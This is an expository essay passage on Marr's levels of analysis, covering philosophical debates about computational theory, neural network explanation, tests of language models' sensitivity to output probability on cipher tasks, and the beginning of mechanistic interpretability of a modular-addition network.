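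Stereo matching is a useful test of the competing views. Marr and Poggio's theory describes a system that pairs items in two images, giving each item at most one partner and keeping disparity smooth almost everywhere. If this system were moved to a world where spikes covered every surface, depth would jump from point to point, so the smooth pairing would usually be wrong. The question is whether the computational theory would still be true.

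Frances Egan holds that a computational theory specifies only a mathematical function, as Shagrir and Bechtel explain in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*. Given the same two images, the system would produce the same pairs even if the images did not come from surfaces. She treats the fact that they do come from surfaces as a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain. An advantage of this view is that we can state what a device computes without first deciding what its signals represent.

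Shagrir and Bechtel think this leaves out half of the theory. A computational theory must also explain why the function suits the task, and in the spiky world that explanation would be false. In their view, a function suits its task when it mirrors a relation in the world, as the integration in the eye-movement circuit mirrors the relation between velocity and position. Marr's own words support them, since he wrote of zero-crossings that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we can say why.

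The psychologist John Anderson proposed a third view in 1990, called rational analysis. The theorist works out the best solution to a problem, given people's goals and environment, and then compares their behaviour with it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) similarly defines the computational level by the problem and its ideal solution. In the spiky world, the ideal solution would be a different function, and the transplanted system would perform badly.

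Even in our world, an ideal observer would treat smoothness as a probability, not a rule. Suppose a smooth pairing is 19 times as likely as a jagged one before the observer looks, but the image details are 50 times as likely if the jagged pairing is correct. The odds are then 50 to 19 in favour of the jagged pairing. Marr wrote that a computational theory shows the function to be "optimal in some sense", but Shagrir and Bechtel allow for rough shortcuts that work only because of how the world happens to be.

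Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a computational theory is a sketch of a mechanism, a description with some parts missing. On this view, "It pairs items under two rules" stands in for whatever neurons do the pairing. The sketch would still be accurate in a world of spiky surfaces, because the neurons would be the same. Shagrir and Bechtel object that the computational level concerns what is outside the system, while the other two levels concern what is inside it. This is a good objection, because adding the neurons to the sketch would never supply the fact that most surfaces are smooth.

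### Peacocke's level 1.5

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed a "level 1.5" between the computational and algorithmic levels. An account at this level specifies the information a system draws on, but not the steps by which it uses that information.

Suppose, for example, that two children know all 100 products of the digits 0 to 9. One has memorised 100 separate facts, while the other has memorised 55 and knows that the order of the digits doesn't matter. They give the same answers, so they compute the same function. If a teacher convinces both children that 7 × 8 is 54, the first will still answer 56 when asked for 8 × 7, but the second will answer 54. This shows what information each child uses, but not which algorithm. The second child might always put the larger digit first, or might try both orders.

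If the computational level contains only a function, as Egan holds, there is room below it for Peacocke's level 1.5, which describes the information a system uses. Marr's constraints are facts about the world, not about what a system uses, so they belong elsewhere even though they seem to fill the same gap. For example, a machine could store the correct pairing for every possible pair of images. Its answers would be right because surfaces are smooth, but it would never use that fact in a calculation.

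### Three questions at every scale

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argued that the scheme mixes two kinds of change in description, changes of grain and changes of context. A mechanic changes the grain by going from talking about a valve to talking about its parts. Context matters when the same air valve in a carburettor is called a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Calling it a choke adds information about its surroundings without changing the grain. Moving between Marr's levels usually changes both, but since each can change without the other, there is no reason to expect exactly three levels.

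McClamrock instead allows any number of levels of organisation and asks the same three questions at each: what the parts and steps are, what they contribute to the larger system, and how the system carries out its most basic steps. Suppose a program takes the first item from a list of students sorted by mark. In context, that step finds the best student. The computer carries it out with a series of machine instructions, and one can ask the three questions again about those instructions, so implementation doesn't have to mean hardware.

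This view helps with a dispute from 1985. Donald Broadbent held that conventional theories in psychology were at the algorithmic level, and that the neural networks of James McClelland and David Rumelhart were only at the level of implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their networks were also at the algorithmic level and competed directly with Broadbent's theory. McClamrock saw no point in arguing over the label, because a network could carry out the basic steps of a conventional algorithm. Whether it does is a question of fact, which depends on whether the conventional theory matches what the network does closely enough over the normal range of conditions. Similarly, we can treat a device as an adder if it fails only for enormous numbers, but not if it fails for anything above 7.

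Other researchers divide the levels differently for their own purposes. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), Allen Newell and John Anderson suggested separating an algorithm from the mental architecture that runs it. Love complains that Marr put all of neuroscience into one level, although it has several levels of its own. For example, a receptor helps strengthen a synapse, which helps the hippocampus store memories of places. Naud and Longtin (2023), in *Connecting levels of analysis in the computational era*, use four levels (observations, models, algorithms and functions), partly because each calls for different expertise. Pillow prefers to distinguish models that describe data from models that derive the best solution to a problem.

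### Computing without digits

Maley (2021), in *The physicality of representation*, argues that the algorithmic and implementational levels merge in an analogue computer, leaving fewer levels. A digital machine represents a number by its digits, and the numeral 55 is not physically bigger than the numeral 54. An analogue device represents a number by a physical quantity that grows with it, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with temperature. The quantity may change in jumps, like the position of a ticking clock's hand.

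Integration illustrates the difference. A digital computer divides time into short steps and adds up the results digit by digit, and we can describe this algorithm without mentioning transistors. A mechanical integrator has a small wheel that rests upright on a spinning disc, and the disc turns the wheel faster when the wheel is farther from the centre. Suppose the disc turns once a second and the wheel has a radius of 1 cm. The wheel then turns twice a second at 2 cm from the centre and once a second at 1 cm. After three seconds at 2 cm and two seconds at 1 cm, it has made

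2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 turns

which is the integral of its distance from the centre over time. An electronic integrator does the same with voltages in a circuit that feeds its output back to its input. In Maley's view neither device follows an algorithm. To explain how either one represents and transforms numbers, one has to describe its physics.

One could object that the wheel and the circuit can be described in the same terms if we leave out the rotations and voltages. Maley replies that this leaves only the fact that both integrate, which belongs to the computational level. But Bechtel and Shagrir point out that some patterns of organisation also work in many materials. For example, two components that inhibit each other can form a switch that tends to stay on or off. Biologists often find this pattern in networks of genes. It is more specific than a function, yet it doesn't depend on genes.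 The feedback that holds the eyes still could likewise run on electronics. Maley could reply that such a pattern isn't an algorithm in the usual sense, but then the disagreement would be mostly about the word "algorithm".

Maley believes that neural computation is analogue. For example, stretch receptors in a muscle fire faster when the muscle carries more weight. The blog post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, which treats neural computation as a kind of its own, accepts his conclusion given how he defines "analogue".

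### One network at three levels

Pillow's test case is the recurrent neural network, an artificial network whose units feed their activity back into the network, so each state depends on the previous one. Some researchers place such networks at the computational level. Pillow thinks Marr would have disagreed, and that one could argue for placing them at any of the three levels.

The smallest example has a single unit with activity h, input x and a connection of strength w from the unit to itself:

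hₜ = w · hₜ₋₁ + xₜ

If w = 1, the unit keeps a running total, so three inputs of 1 take it to 1, 2 and 3. If w = 0.9, old inputs fade and it goes to 1, 1.9 and 2.71. In this network, then, a single connection decides what the unit computes. In a 2012 debate that Pillow quotes, the neuroscientist Tony Movshon said that Marr must be wrong if the connection *is* the computation.

But different connections can also compute the same function. Take two units, each of which receives half of the input plus half of the two units' combined previous activity. Their combined activity is the same running total, although neither unit holds it alone. There are therefore three separate claims to test: that a brain area keeps a running total, that one cell stores it, and that a particular synapse feeds the activity back. A researcher could test the first by presenting new inputs, the second by recording from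 cells and the third by blocking the synapse. Researchers can use a recurrent network to make any of these claims, so the network by itself doesn't belong to a level.

Researchers have used recurrent networks in several of these ways. Song, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks*, train networks on tasks that animals perform. Training specifies the correct output but not how to produce it, so the trained network is a source of hypotheses about mechanisms. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, work in the opposite direction, from neurons' responses to the network's purpose. They assume that neurons drive their network towards desirable states, and use the responses to infer which states those are.

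Labels can still cause confusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a single method that many trained networks share, and calls it both a computational-level solution and an abstract algorithm. In Marr's terms, a method of computing something is an algorithm, however abstract it is.

### Learning and evolution as levels

Marr's *Vision* explains what a visual system does, but not how a brain comes to do it. Poggio called this a surprising omission in 2012 and proposed a longer list, from top to bottom:

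1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

Poggio's reason was partly practical. People can train a machine to recognise objects without understanding which algorithms or constraints it uses, so some researchers consider an account of learning a sufficient explanation. By the same argument, someone who could evolve learning machines wouldn't need to understand how they learn. Poggio still held that full understanding requires every level.

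He also showed how thinking about learning can lead to a theory of the task. By his estimate, an object produces at least 1,000 distinguishable images as it moves across the field of view, another factor of 1,000 as it turns in depth, and factors of 10 each as it rotates in the picture plane and changes size:

10³ × 10³ × 10 × 10 = 10⁸

People can probably distinguish no more than 1,000 kinds of dog, so most of the variation in images of dogs comes from viewpoint. A system that could discount viewpoint might learn to recognise a face from one example instead of about a hundred million. Poggio concluded that the main job of the brain's object-recognition pathway is to learn how images change with viewpoint and then ignore those changes.

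The same paper dismissed deep learning networks as "likely to be just a distraction". Later that year, a network built by Krizhevsky and colleagues won the image-recognition contest by a wide margin. So Poggio was right that training could produce machines that see without anyone understanding their algorithms, but wrong about which kind of training would do it.

Poggio printed two objections to his own proposal. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on shape recognition, suggested that learning has its own three levels: the mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms, and mechanisms in the cortex. His suggestion fits well with research on dopamine, which Willshaw and colleagues described at all three levels. Joel Leibo asked whether evolution was anything more than one particular learning algorithm. He also doubted that anyone could completely describe a system at the level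 of learning. For example, an account of a child's schooling can explain how she learned to add without describing what she does when she adds.

Nishihara and Leibo have the better argument if levels are different ways of describing one process. Poggio partly conceded this when he wrote that other ways of organising the levels might be more logical, and that he mainly wanted to reflect what scientists now count as understanding.

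Nishihara's division also prevents a common mix-up in machine learning between the algorithm that trains a network and the algorithm the trained network runs. Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed applied Marr's scheme to artificial intelligence in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020). *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) recounts that they considered a program that learns which actions bring the most reward, and put its learning procedure at the algorithmic level. That procedure explains how the network learns, but the trained network uses another algorithm to turn what it observes into an action. To find that algorithm, researchers must interpret the network's internal activity, because otherwise they can only list its arithmetic.

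### Objective, learning rule and architecture

Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) proposed a different three-part explanation in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They argued that there may be no short description of what the neurons in a large trained network compute, so researchers should instead explain the network by its training objective, its learning rule (the procedure that changes the connections) and its architecture (the arrangement of units and connections). Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, had already suggested that the brain optimises many objectives, which differ between regions and over development.

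A network with two connections shows how these ingredients interact. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at zero, and the only training example is that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. The objective is to minimise ½(y − 2)², and the learning rule repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces this quantity. Any two weights that add up to 2 solve the problem, so the example doesn't determine the output for a new input such as (1, 0). The table shows what happens when one ingredient changes:

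| Change | w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rule: w₁ learns three times as fast | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Architecture: no second connection | 2 | – | 2 |
| Objective: add ½(w₁² + w₂²), which favours small weights | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Training data: add the example that (1, 0) should give 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With both training examples, the weights reach 2 and 0 even if w₁ learns three times as fast. In this network, the learning rule affects the final weights only when the other ingredients allow more than one solution.

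Training data matter as much as the other ingredients, and later accounts often list them separately, as *Beyond the reducing valve* does in its list of four. It also cites a large comparison in which networks with very different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual responses almost equally well. A network's success at predicting neural activity is therefore weak evidence that the brain has the same objective or architecture. The title of a paper by Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, suggests that an experiment can count against a particular combination of ingredients, but not against neural networks in general.

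A network's architecture can change the algorithm it learns. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* describes networks that learn to remember sequences. Ordinary recurrent networks keep the items in separate slots, as the prefrontal cortex seems to do, while recurrent networks with an added memory store learn to track position, as the hippocampal region does. Whittington and Dorrell guess that learning rules, which govern how synapses change, matter less. These rules can at least leave detectable traces. In 2020 Aran Nayebi and colleagues trained many networks with four different rules and found that a classifier could often identify the rule from measurements taken during training.

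This scheme doesn't replace a computational theory. As with the model of the fly's visual system, someone would still have to find the facts about the world that make the task solvable.

### Which disagreements change the research

The dispute over the number of levels is mostly about words, because both sides would largely run the same experiments and draw the same conclusions. Poggio and Nishihara would both study the mathematics, algorithms and neurons involved in learning, whether or not learning has a level of its own. Egan would have as much reason as Shagrir and Bechtel to find out how surfaces affect stereo matching, but would not call the result part of the computational theory.

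On Anderson's reading, a researcher who finds that people depart from the ideal solution can keep the theory, as Bayesian modellers do, and look for the limits that hold people back. A researcher working at Peacocke's level could check whether correcting or causing one error changes other answers. If Maley is right, neuroscientists need to know whether the rate or the timing of pulses carries the information before they can work out how the brain represents something, so they can't leave the physical details for later.

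The proposal by Richards and colleagues would change research practice the most. If trained networks usually have no short description, researchers should vary objectives, architectures and data rather than search for an algorithm inside each network. Marr raised the same possibility with his Type 2 problems. Researchers can test it by looking for short algorithms inside trained networks, so it would be a mistake to settle it by definition.

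## Explaining language models by the task they were trained on

Neuroscientists have to discover what a brain circuit is for, but the people who build an artificial network choose its task themselves. Such networks are therefore a favourable case for Marr's priority claim. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begins its training with next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. The network receives the beginning of a text, usually from the internet, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the connections so that the token that did come next would get a higher probability. Over a text of N tokens, the training objective is to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

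L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the network gave to token tᵢ after receiving the tokens before it. Suppose that "letter" follows "I wrote a" three times out of four, and "book" follows it otherwise. A network that gives "letter" a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 at this point in the text, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.94. A probability of 0.75 gives the lowest possible loss, 0.81. The ideal solution to the task is therefore to match the frequencies in the text.

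### The objective as a theory of the task

Hamrick and Mohamed recommended Marr's levels to machine learning researchers in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, partly to make their arguments clearer. Critics had complained that a program trained to play Atari games doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed replied that, at the computational level, the program's goal is to maximise its score, not to learn about objects. Someone who wants the program to learn about objects could change the goal.

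Ku and colleagues argue in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that researchers can start from a language model's training objective and reason towards its behaviour. Most of the model is hard to interpret, but people wrote down the objective and understand it well.

The training objective alone is not a complete computational theory in Marr's sense, because it leaves out the facts about text that make the next token predictable. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) filled part of this gap. Adapting a list from John Anderson's rational analysis, they described the problem a model faces in terms of its training task, the text it learns from, and its architecture, though Marr would have put the architecture at a lower level. They compared this with explaining animals by the problems they evolved to solve. For example, Clark's nutcrackers store thousands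 of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds.

The goal to analyse isn't always obvious, either. Hamrick and Mohamed's examples include a hospital system whose goal is to improve outcomes by predicting when patients will get worse. Training could reward the predictions without measuring the outcomes.

### Why a likely answer should be easier

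Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction, and the "embers" are traces of it in tasks that seem unrelated to predicting text. McCoy and colleagues' main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Each coded message has one correct solution, so it shouldn't matter whether that solution is a common sentence or a strange one.

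A language model treats a coded message as an input and looks for a probable continuation. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output maximizes P(input | output) · P(output), since P(input) is the same for every candidate. The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the coded message. The second, the prior, is the probability of the candidate as a piece of text. If the likelihood is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, the prior makes no difference. But a network learns its likelihoods from examples and will rarely get them exactly right.

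GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, once had to decode a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons". It answered that they "were changed". In code the two words differ by a single letter. Suppose that "changed" is 200 times as probable as "chanted" in this sentence, and set the prior of "chanted" to 1. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the quality of the likelihoods:

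| Likelihoods | Score for "chanted" | Score for "changed" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 200 = 0 | chanted |
| Slightly noisy | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 | chanted |
| Noisier | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.01 × 200 = 2 | changed |
| Uninformative | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 × 200 = 2 | changed |

McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this analysis. Models should do better when the correct output is probable text. They should do better on tasks that are common in the training text, because more examples make the likelihoods more precise. They should also sometimes do better on probable inputs, but this effect should be weaker, since networks can usually handle new inputs. In a footnote, McCoy and colleagues leave open whether models actually compute a likelihood and a prior. They claim only that models should behave as if they do, and they identify this as an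 analysis at Marr's computational level.

### Tests on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 varied in all three of the predicted ways:

| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Scrambled words: 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Scrambled words: 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | Answer is 30: 97% | Answer is 29: 17% |
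| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 · x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | 7/5 · x + 31: 0% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Rarely mentioned: 23% |

The difficulty of the tasks can't easily explain these gaps. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages encoded with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. Sorting numbers is a good control because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, whereas alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in web text as reverse alphabetical order. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions, with 82 and 80 percent correct.

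With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. GPT-4 nevertheless decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21 percent correctly. Decoding produces English, while encoding produces what looks like gibberish, so the probability of the output seems to matter more than that of the input.

The errors are even better evidence, because the theory predicts which wrong answers a model should give. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with an unlikely word of similar spelling, as in "a bridge of their owl". GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift of 10, and it often produced famous sayings instead. Given a coded sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper, it began writing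 Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The last row of the "chanted" table would lead one to expect this.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Output probability affected accuracy in nearly every case. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests that it had learned a more general method, but it too did especially well with a shift of 13.

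Some details fit this explanation less well. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the public collection of web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's actual training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have contained these shifts in different proportions. They also concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely outputs. The results therefore support explaining the models by the statistics of text, but they don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause.

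### Models trained to reason

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long "chain of thought" before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1 decoded 92 percent of ciphers correctly when the answer was most probable and 47 percent when it was least probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. The researchers found a difference between sorting in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order only when they used lists in which every word began with "i".

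They could also count the tokens o1 used before answering. It used more tokens when the correct answer was an unlikely string, and sometimes used more on rare tasks even when accuracy didn't differ. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent, but it used far more tokens on the second task.

Later work on ciphers is consistent with this, though it doesn't replicate it exactly. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models including o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. Names are hard to guess from context, so a bias towards likely text could be the cause, though the benchmark doesn't isolate it. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), better instructions improved accuracy most on the less common shifts, perhaps because they told the models how to wrap around from the end of the alphabet to the beginning.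 If so, part of the difficulty with rare shifts lies in carrying out the procedure. The instructions also helped some of the weaker reasoning models.

The most recent study measures a model's preferences more directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced each one. They assumed that

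log-odds of an answer = prior preference + evidence in the prompt + noise

A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so averaging over many strings reveals the prior preference. All three models favoured certain shifts. The larger Gemma 3 model strongly favoured a single one, possibly because of Caesar's cipher. But the answers were numbers, and small numbers are common in all kinds of text, so the preference may have nothing to do with ciphers. Cheng and colleagues also stress that their Bayesian model summarises behaviour and doesn't describe a mechanism.

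None of these studies tests the most capable models of late 2026, so they can't show how large the effect still is in those.

### Comparison with an ideal

Researchers can also work at the computational level without using the training objective. They choose a problem, work out the ideal solution, and look for departures from it. Probability theory provides convenient tests, because a coherent set of judgements must satisfy certain identities. One is

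P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5, both 0.4 and at least one 0.8, the sum of the first two minus the sum of the last two is −0.1, when it should be 0. At least one of the four probabilities must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about the weather.

Ku and colleagues report that when Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths combined GPT-4's judgements into identities like this, the results departed systematically from zero, much as people's do. GPT-4's answers to repeated questions about the same event also varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale, which is true of people as well. One process that would produce this pattern is estimating a probability p from n remembered or imagined cases. The variance of such an estimate is

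p(1 − p) / n

With ten cases, this is 0.025 at p = 0.5 but 0.009 at p = 0.1. The curve suggests an algorithm but doesn't establish one, because other processes could produce the same curve.

A model's probability judgements can satisfy one identity of probability theory and still be incoherent. Suppose a model reports 0.8p + 0.1 instead of p, which pulls its judgements towards 0.5. Its judgements of A and not-A will still add up to 1, as they should. But its judgements of "A and B" and "A and not B" will add up to 0.1 more than its judgement of A. We can therefore learn more about the process behind the judgements from the pattern of successes and failures than from any one test.

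Newer studies complicate the comparison with people. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that models could estimate how often combinations of outcomes occurred, but had more trouble deriving conditional probabilities from those estimates. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that reasoning models' judgements of likelihood, even when pooled across all the models, matched the distribution of human judgements less well than one group of people matched another.

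Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on the ideal it is judged against. People wrote most of the training text, and their judgements of probability are often incoherent. A perfect predictor of that text would reproduce their incoherence, so an answer can violate the axioms of probability and still meet the training objective. The ideal also depends on what the user wants from the system. If a question asks which of two people is bad with computers and the text gives no clue, the right answer is that one can't tell. A standard benchmark of social bias scores such questions, in effect, by subtracting the share of answers that contradict a stereotype from the share that follow it. A model that follows the stereotype 20 percent of the time and otherwise declines to guess scores 0.2. So does a model that follows it 50 percent of the time, contradicts it 30 percent and declines 20 percent.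 Cheng and colleagues found this kind of difference behind similar scores in one of the Gemma models, which mostly declined to guess about religion but usually guessed about disability.

### From the objective to the learned function

The objective specifies what training rewarded, which may differ from what the trained network computes. The cipher results are an example. An ideal predictor would decode a shift of 2 as accurately as a shift of 1, and strange sentences as accurately as ordinary ones, because its likelihoods would be exact. The embers are departures from this ideal. To predict them, McCoy and colleagues had to assume, in addition to the objective, that the network's likelihoods are noisy and get noisier when examples are rare. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about how networks learn and can't be derived from the task.

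Nor does a low loss guarantee that a network has learned every part of its task. Suppose that one token in ten million belongs to a message with a shift of 2. A network that can't decode such messages and has to spread its guesses evenly over 1,024 possible tokens loses log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits on each of them. This raises its average loss by only

10 / 10,000,000 = 0.000001 bits

Two networks could therefore have almost identical training scores although only one of them can decode the cipher.

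As with the network with two connections, training examples also don't determine how to handle new inputs. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues imagine learners told only that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, because the numbers continue in order. Another may guess "3,4 -> 3", because it shares characters with the example. Both guesses fit the training data perfectly.

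### When the objective changes

Many language models now go through further training with a different objective. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual scheme for mathematics, in which an attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, whatever the steps in between. The paper's experiments imitate this scheme on a smaller scale. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with a stage of this kind, on problems whose answers a program can check. Its developers ran this stage twice to produce two models, using harder problems for the one meant to reason at length.

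Under this new objective, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not it is likely text. If reinforcement learning had erased the effects of the earlier training, o1 should have decoded strange sentences as accurately as ordinary ones. One probable reason it didn't is that reinforcement learning starts from a network that already predicts text and can only strengthen answers the network already produces, so what the network can learn depends partly on its earlier training. A common method draws several attempts at each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If a network solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, about 98 percent of groups of 16 will contain no correct answer and give it nothing to learn from. If it succeeds once in four attempts, about 99 percent of the groups will contain at least one correct answer.

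McCoy and colleagues suggest two other ways that probability could still affect o1. Its chain of thought is also generated text, with the same bias towards likely strings, and o1 may favour a line of reasoning because the answer it leads to looks plausible. They see o1 as support for their approach, since training on reasoning explains its improvement and training on text explains its remaining sensitivity to probability. This is a weaker test than the ones on GPT-4 because, with two objectives and no measure of how much each contributes, the approach could have accommodated almost any result from no improvement to no remaining sensitivity.

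### One objective, different workings

A dispute about human reading bears on how much a language model's probabilities explain. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p(word | context), so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001, words with higher surprisal take more effort to read. Many researchers call the theory computational-level and take the probabilities from whichever language model best fits reading times.

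Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that choosing a model means choosing an algorithm, usually without knowing what it represents. They compared GPT-2 and Pythia, two small models trained on next-token prediction. The two models' probabilities for the words people had used to complete a set of sentences had a correlation of 0.92. To see how the models arrived at these probabilities, the researchers turned each layer's activity into guesses at the next word. In Pythia the probability of people's words rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 it jumped at the last layer. For one unfinished sentence about Easter Island, Pythia's early guesses were strings of brackets and slashes, but GPT-2's were common words such as "the".

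These differences don't by themselves show that surprisal fails as a computational-level theory. Marr expected different algorithms to compute the same function, and he counted that as a reason to describe the function separately. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues have a stronger argument, which is that a number fitted to reading times doesn't explain what readers predict or why. They mention a set of reading times, cited in more than 120 papers, that was originally released with the times misaligned with the text by one word. Surprisal had seemed to work well on it anyway. The comparison also shows that even knowing a language model's objective and most of its outputs doesn't tell us the steps it takes to produce them.

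Griffiths, Lake and colleagues make a similar distinction for symbolic systems, such as grammar, logic and programming languages, which combine symbols by explicit rules. About 67 percent of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shares, although philosophers once argued that neural networks could not match people's ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues conclude that symbolic systems remain useful at the computational level, as descriptions of the problem that people and networks solve. They suggest that networks may solve it approximately by other means, but accept that some may turn out to implement traditional symbolic systems. A network that only approximates a rule could follow it most of the time and still depart from it in ways the rule doesn't explain. For example, language models, like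 people, are more likely to classify an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable.

The shift cipher has an obvious symbolic description: move every letter back by the same number of places. GPT-4's accuracy varied with the shift, so it was not applying a rule that works equally well for every shift. McCoy and colleagues suspect that it had partly memorised the coded forms of particular words, because it encoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones. Holtzman and Tan use the embers studies in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) to argue that experiments on a model's inputs and outputs are a science of behaviour in their own right. They add that work on the insides of networks has so far largely confirmed what researchers already suspected. The GPT-4 experiments ruled out the general rule, but they did not show whether GPT-4 had memorised words or was applying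 a rule for a shift of 13 that went wrong more often on unusual ones.

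## Recovering a network's algorithm from its weights

To learn whether GPT-4 had memorised coded words or was running an unreliable rule, someone would have to look inside the network. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers study other networks. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, they try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations.

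Interpretability researchers have an advantage over physiologists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that we know essentially everything about a network's implementational level. Anyone with the weights can calculate the activity of every unit for any input, change anything and repeat the experiment exactly. They still have to find the algorithm, just as Jonas and Kording still had to when they had a complete record of a microprocessor.

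The best-studied example is a network that adds modulo n, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by n. A clock adds modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers know exactly what the task is and only need to find out how the network does it.

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. It became nearly perfect on those only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

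Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm the network had learned, which others later named the Clock. Let w = 2πk/n, where k is a whole number.

1. Place each number t on a circle, at the point (cos wt, sin wt).
2. Add the angles of a and b by the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and choose the answer with the highest score.

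On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 1 and 7, the Clock adds 30 and 210 degrees and gets 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock. 8 scores 1, and its neighbours 7 and 9 score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score more than 0.99. A network can widen the gap by adding up scores from several circles. With k = 5, neighbouring hours are 150 degrees apart, so 7 and 9 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 8, 0 for 7 and 9, and 1 for the best wrong answers, 6 and 10.

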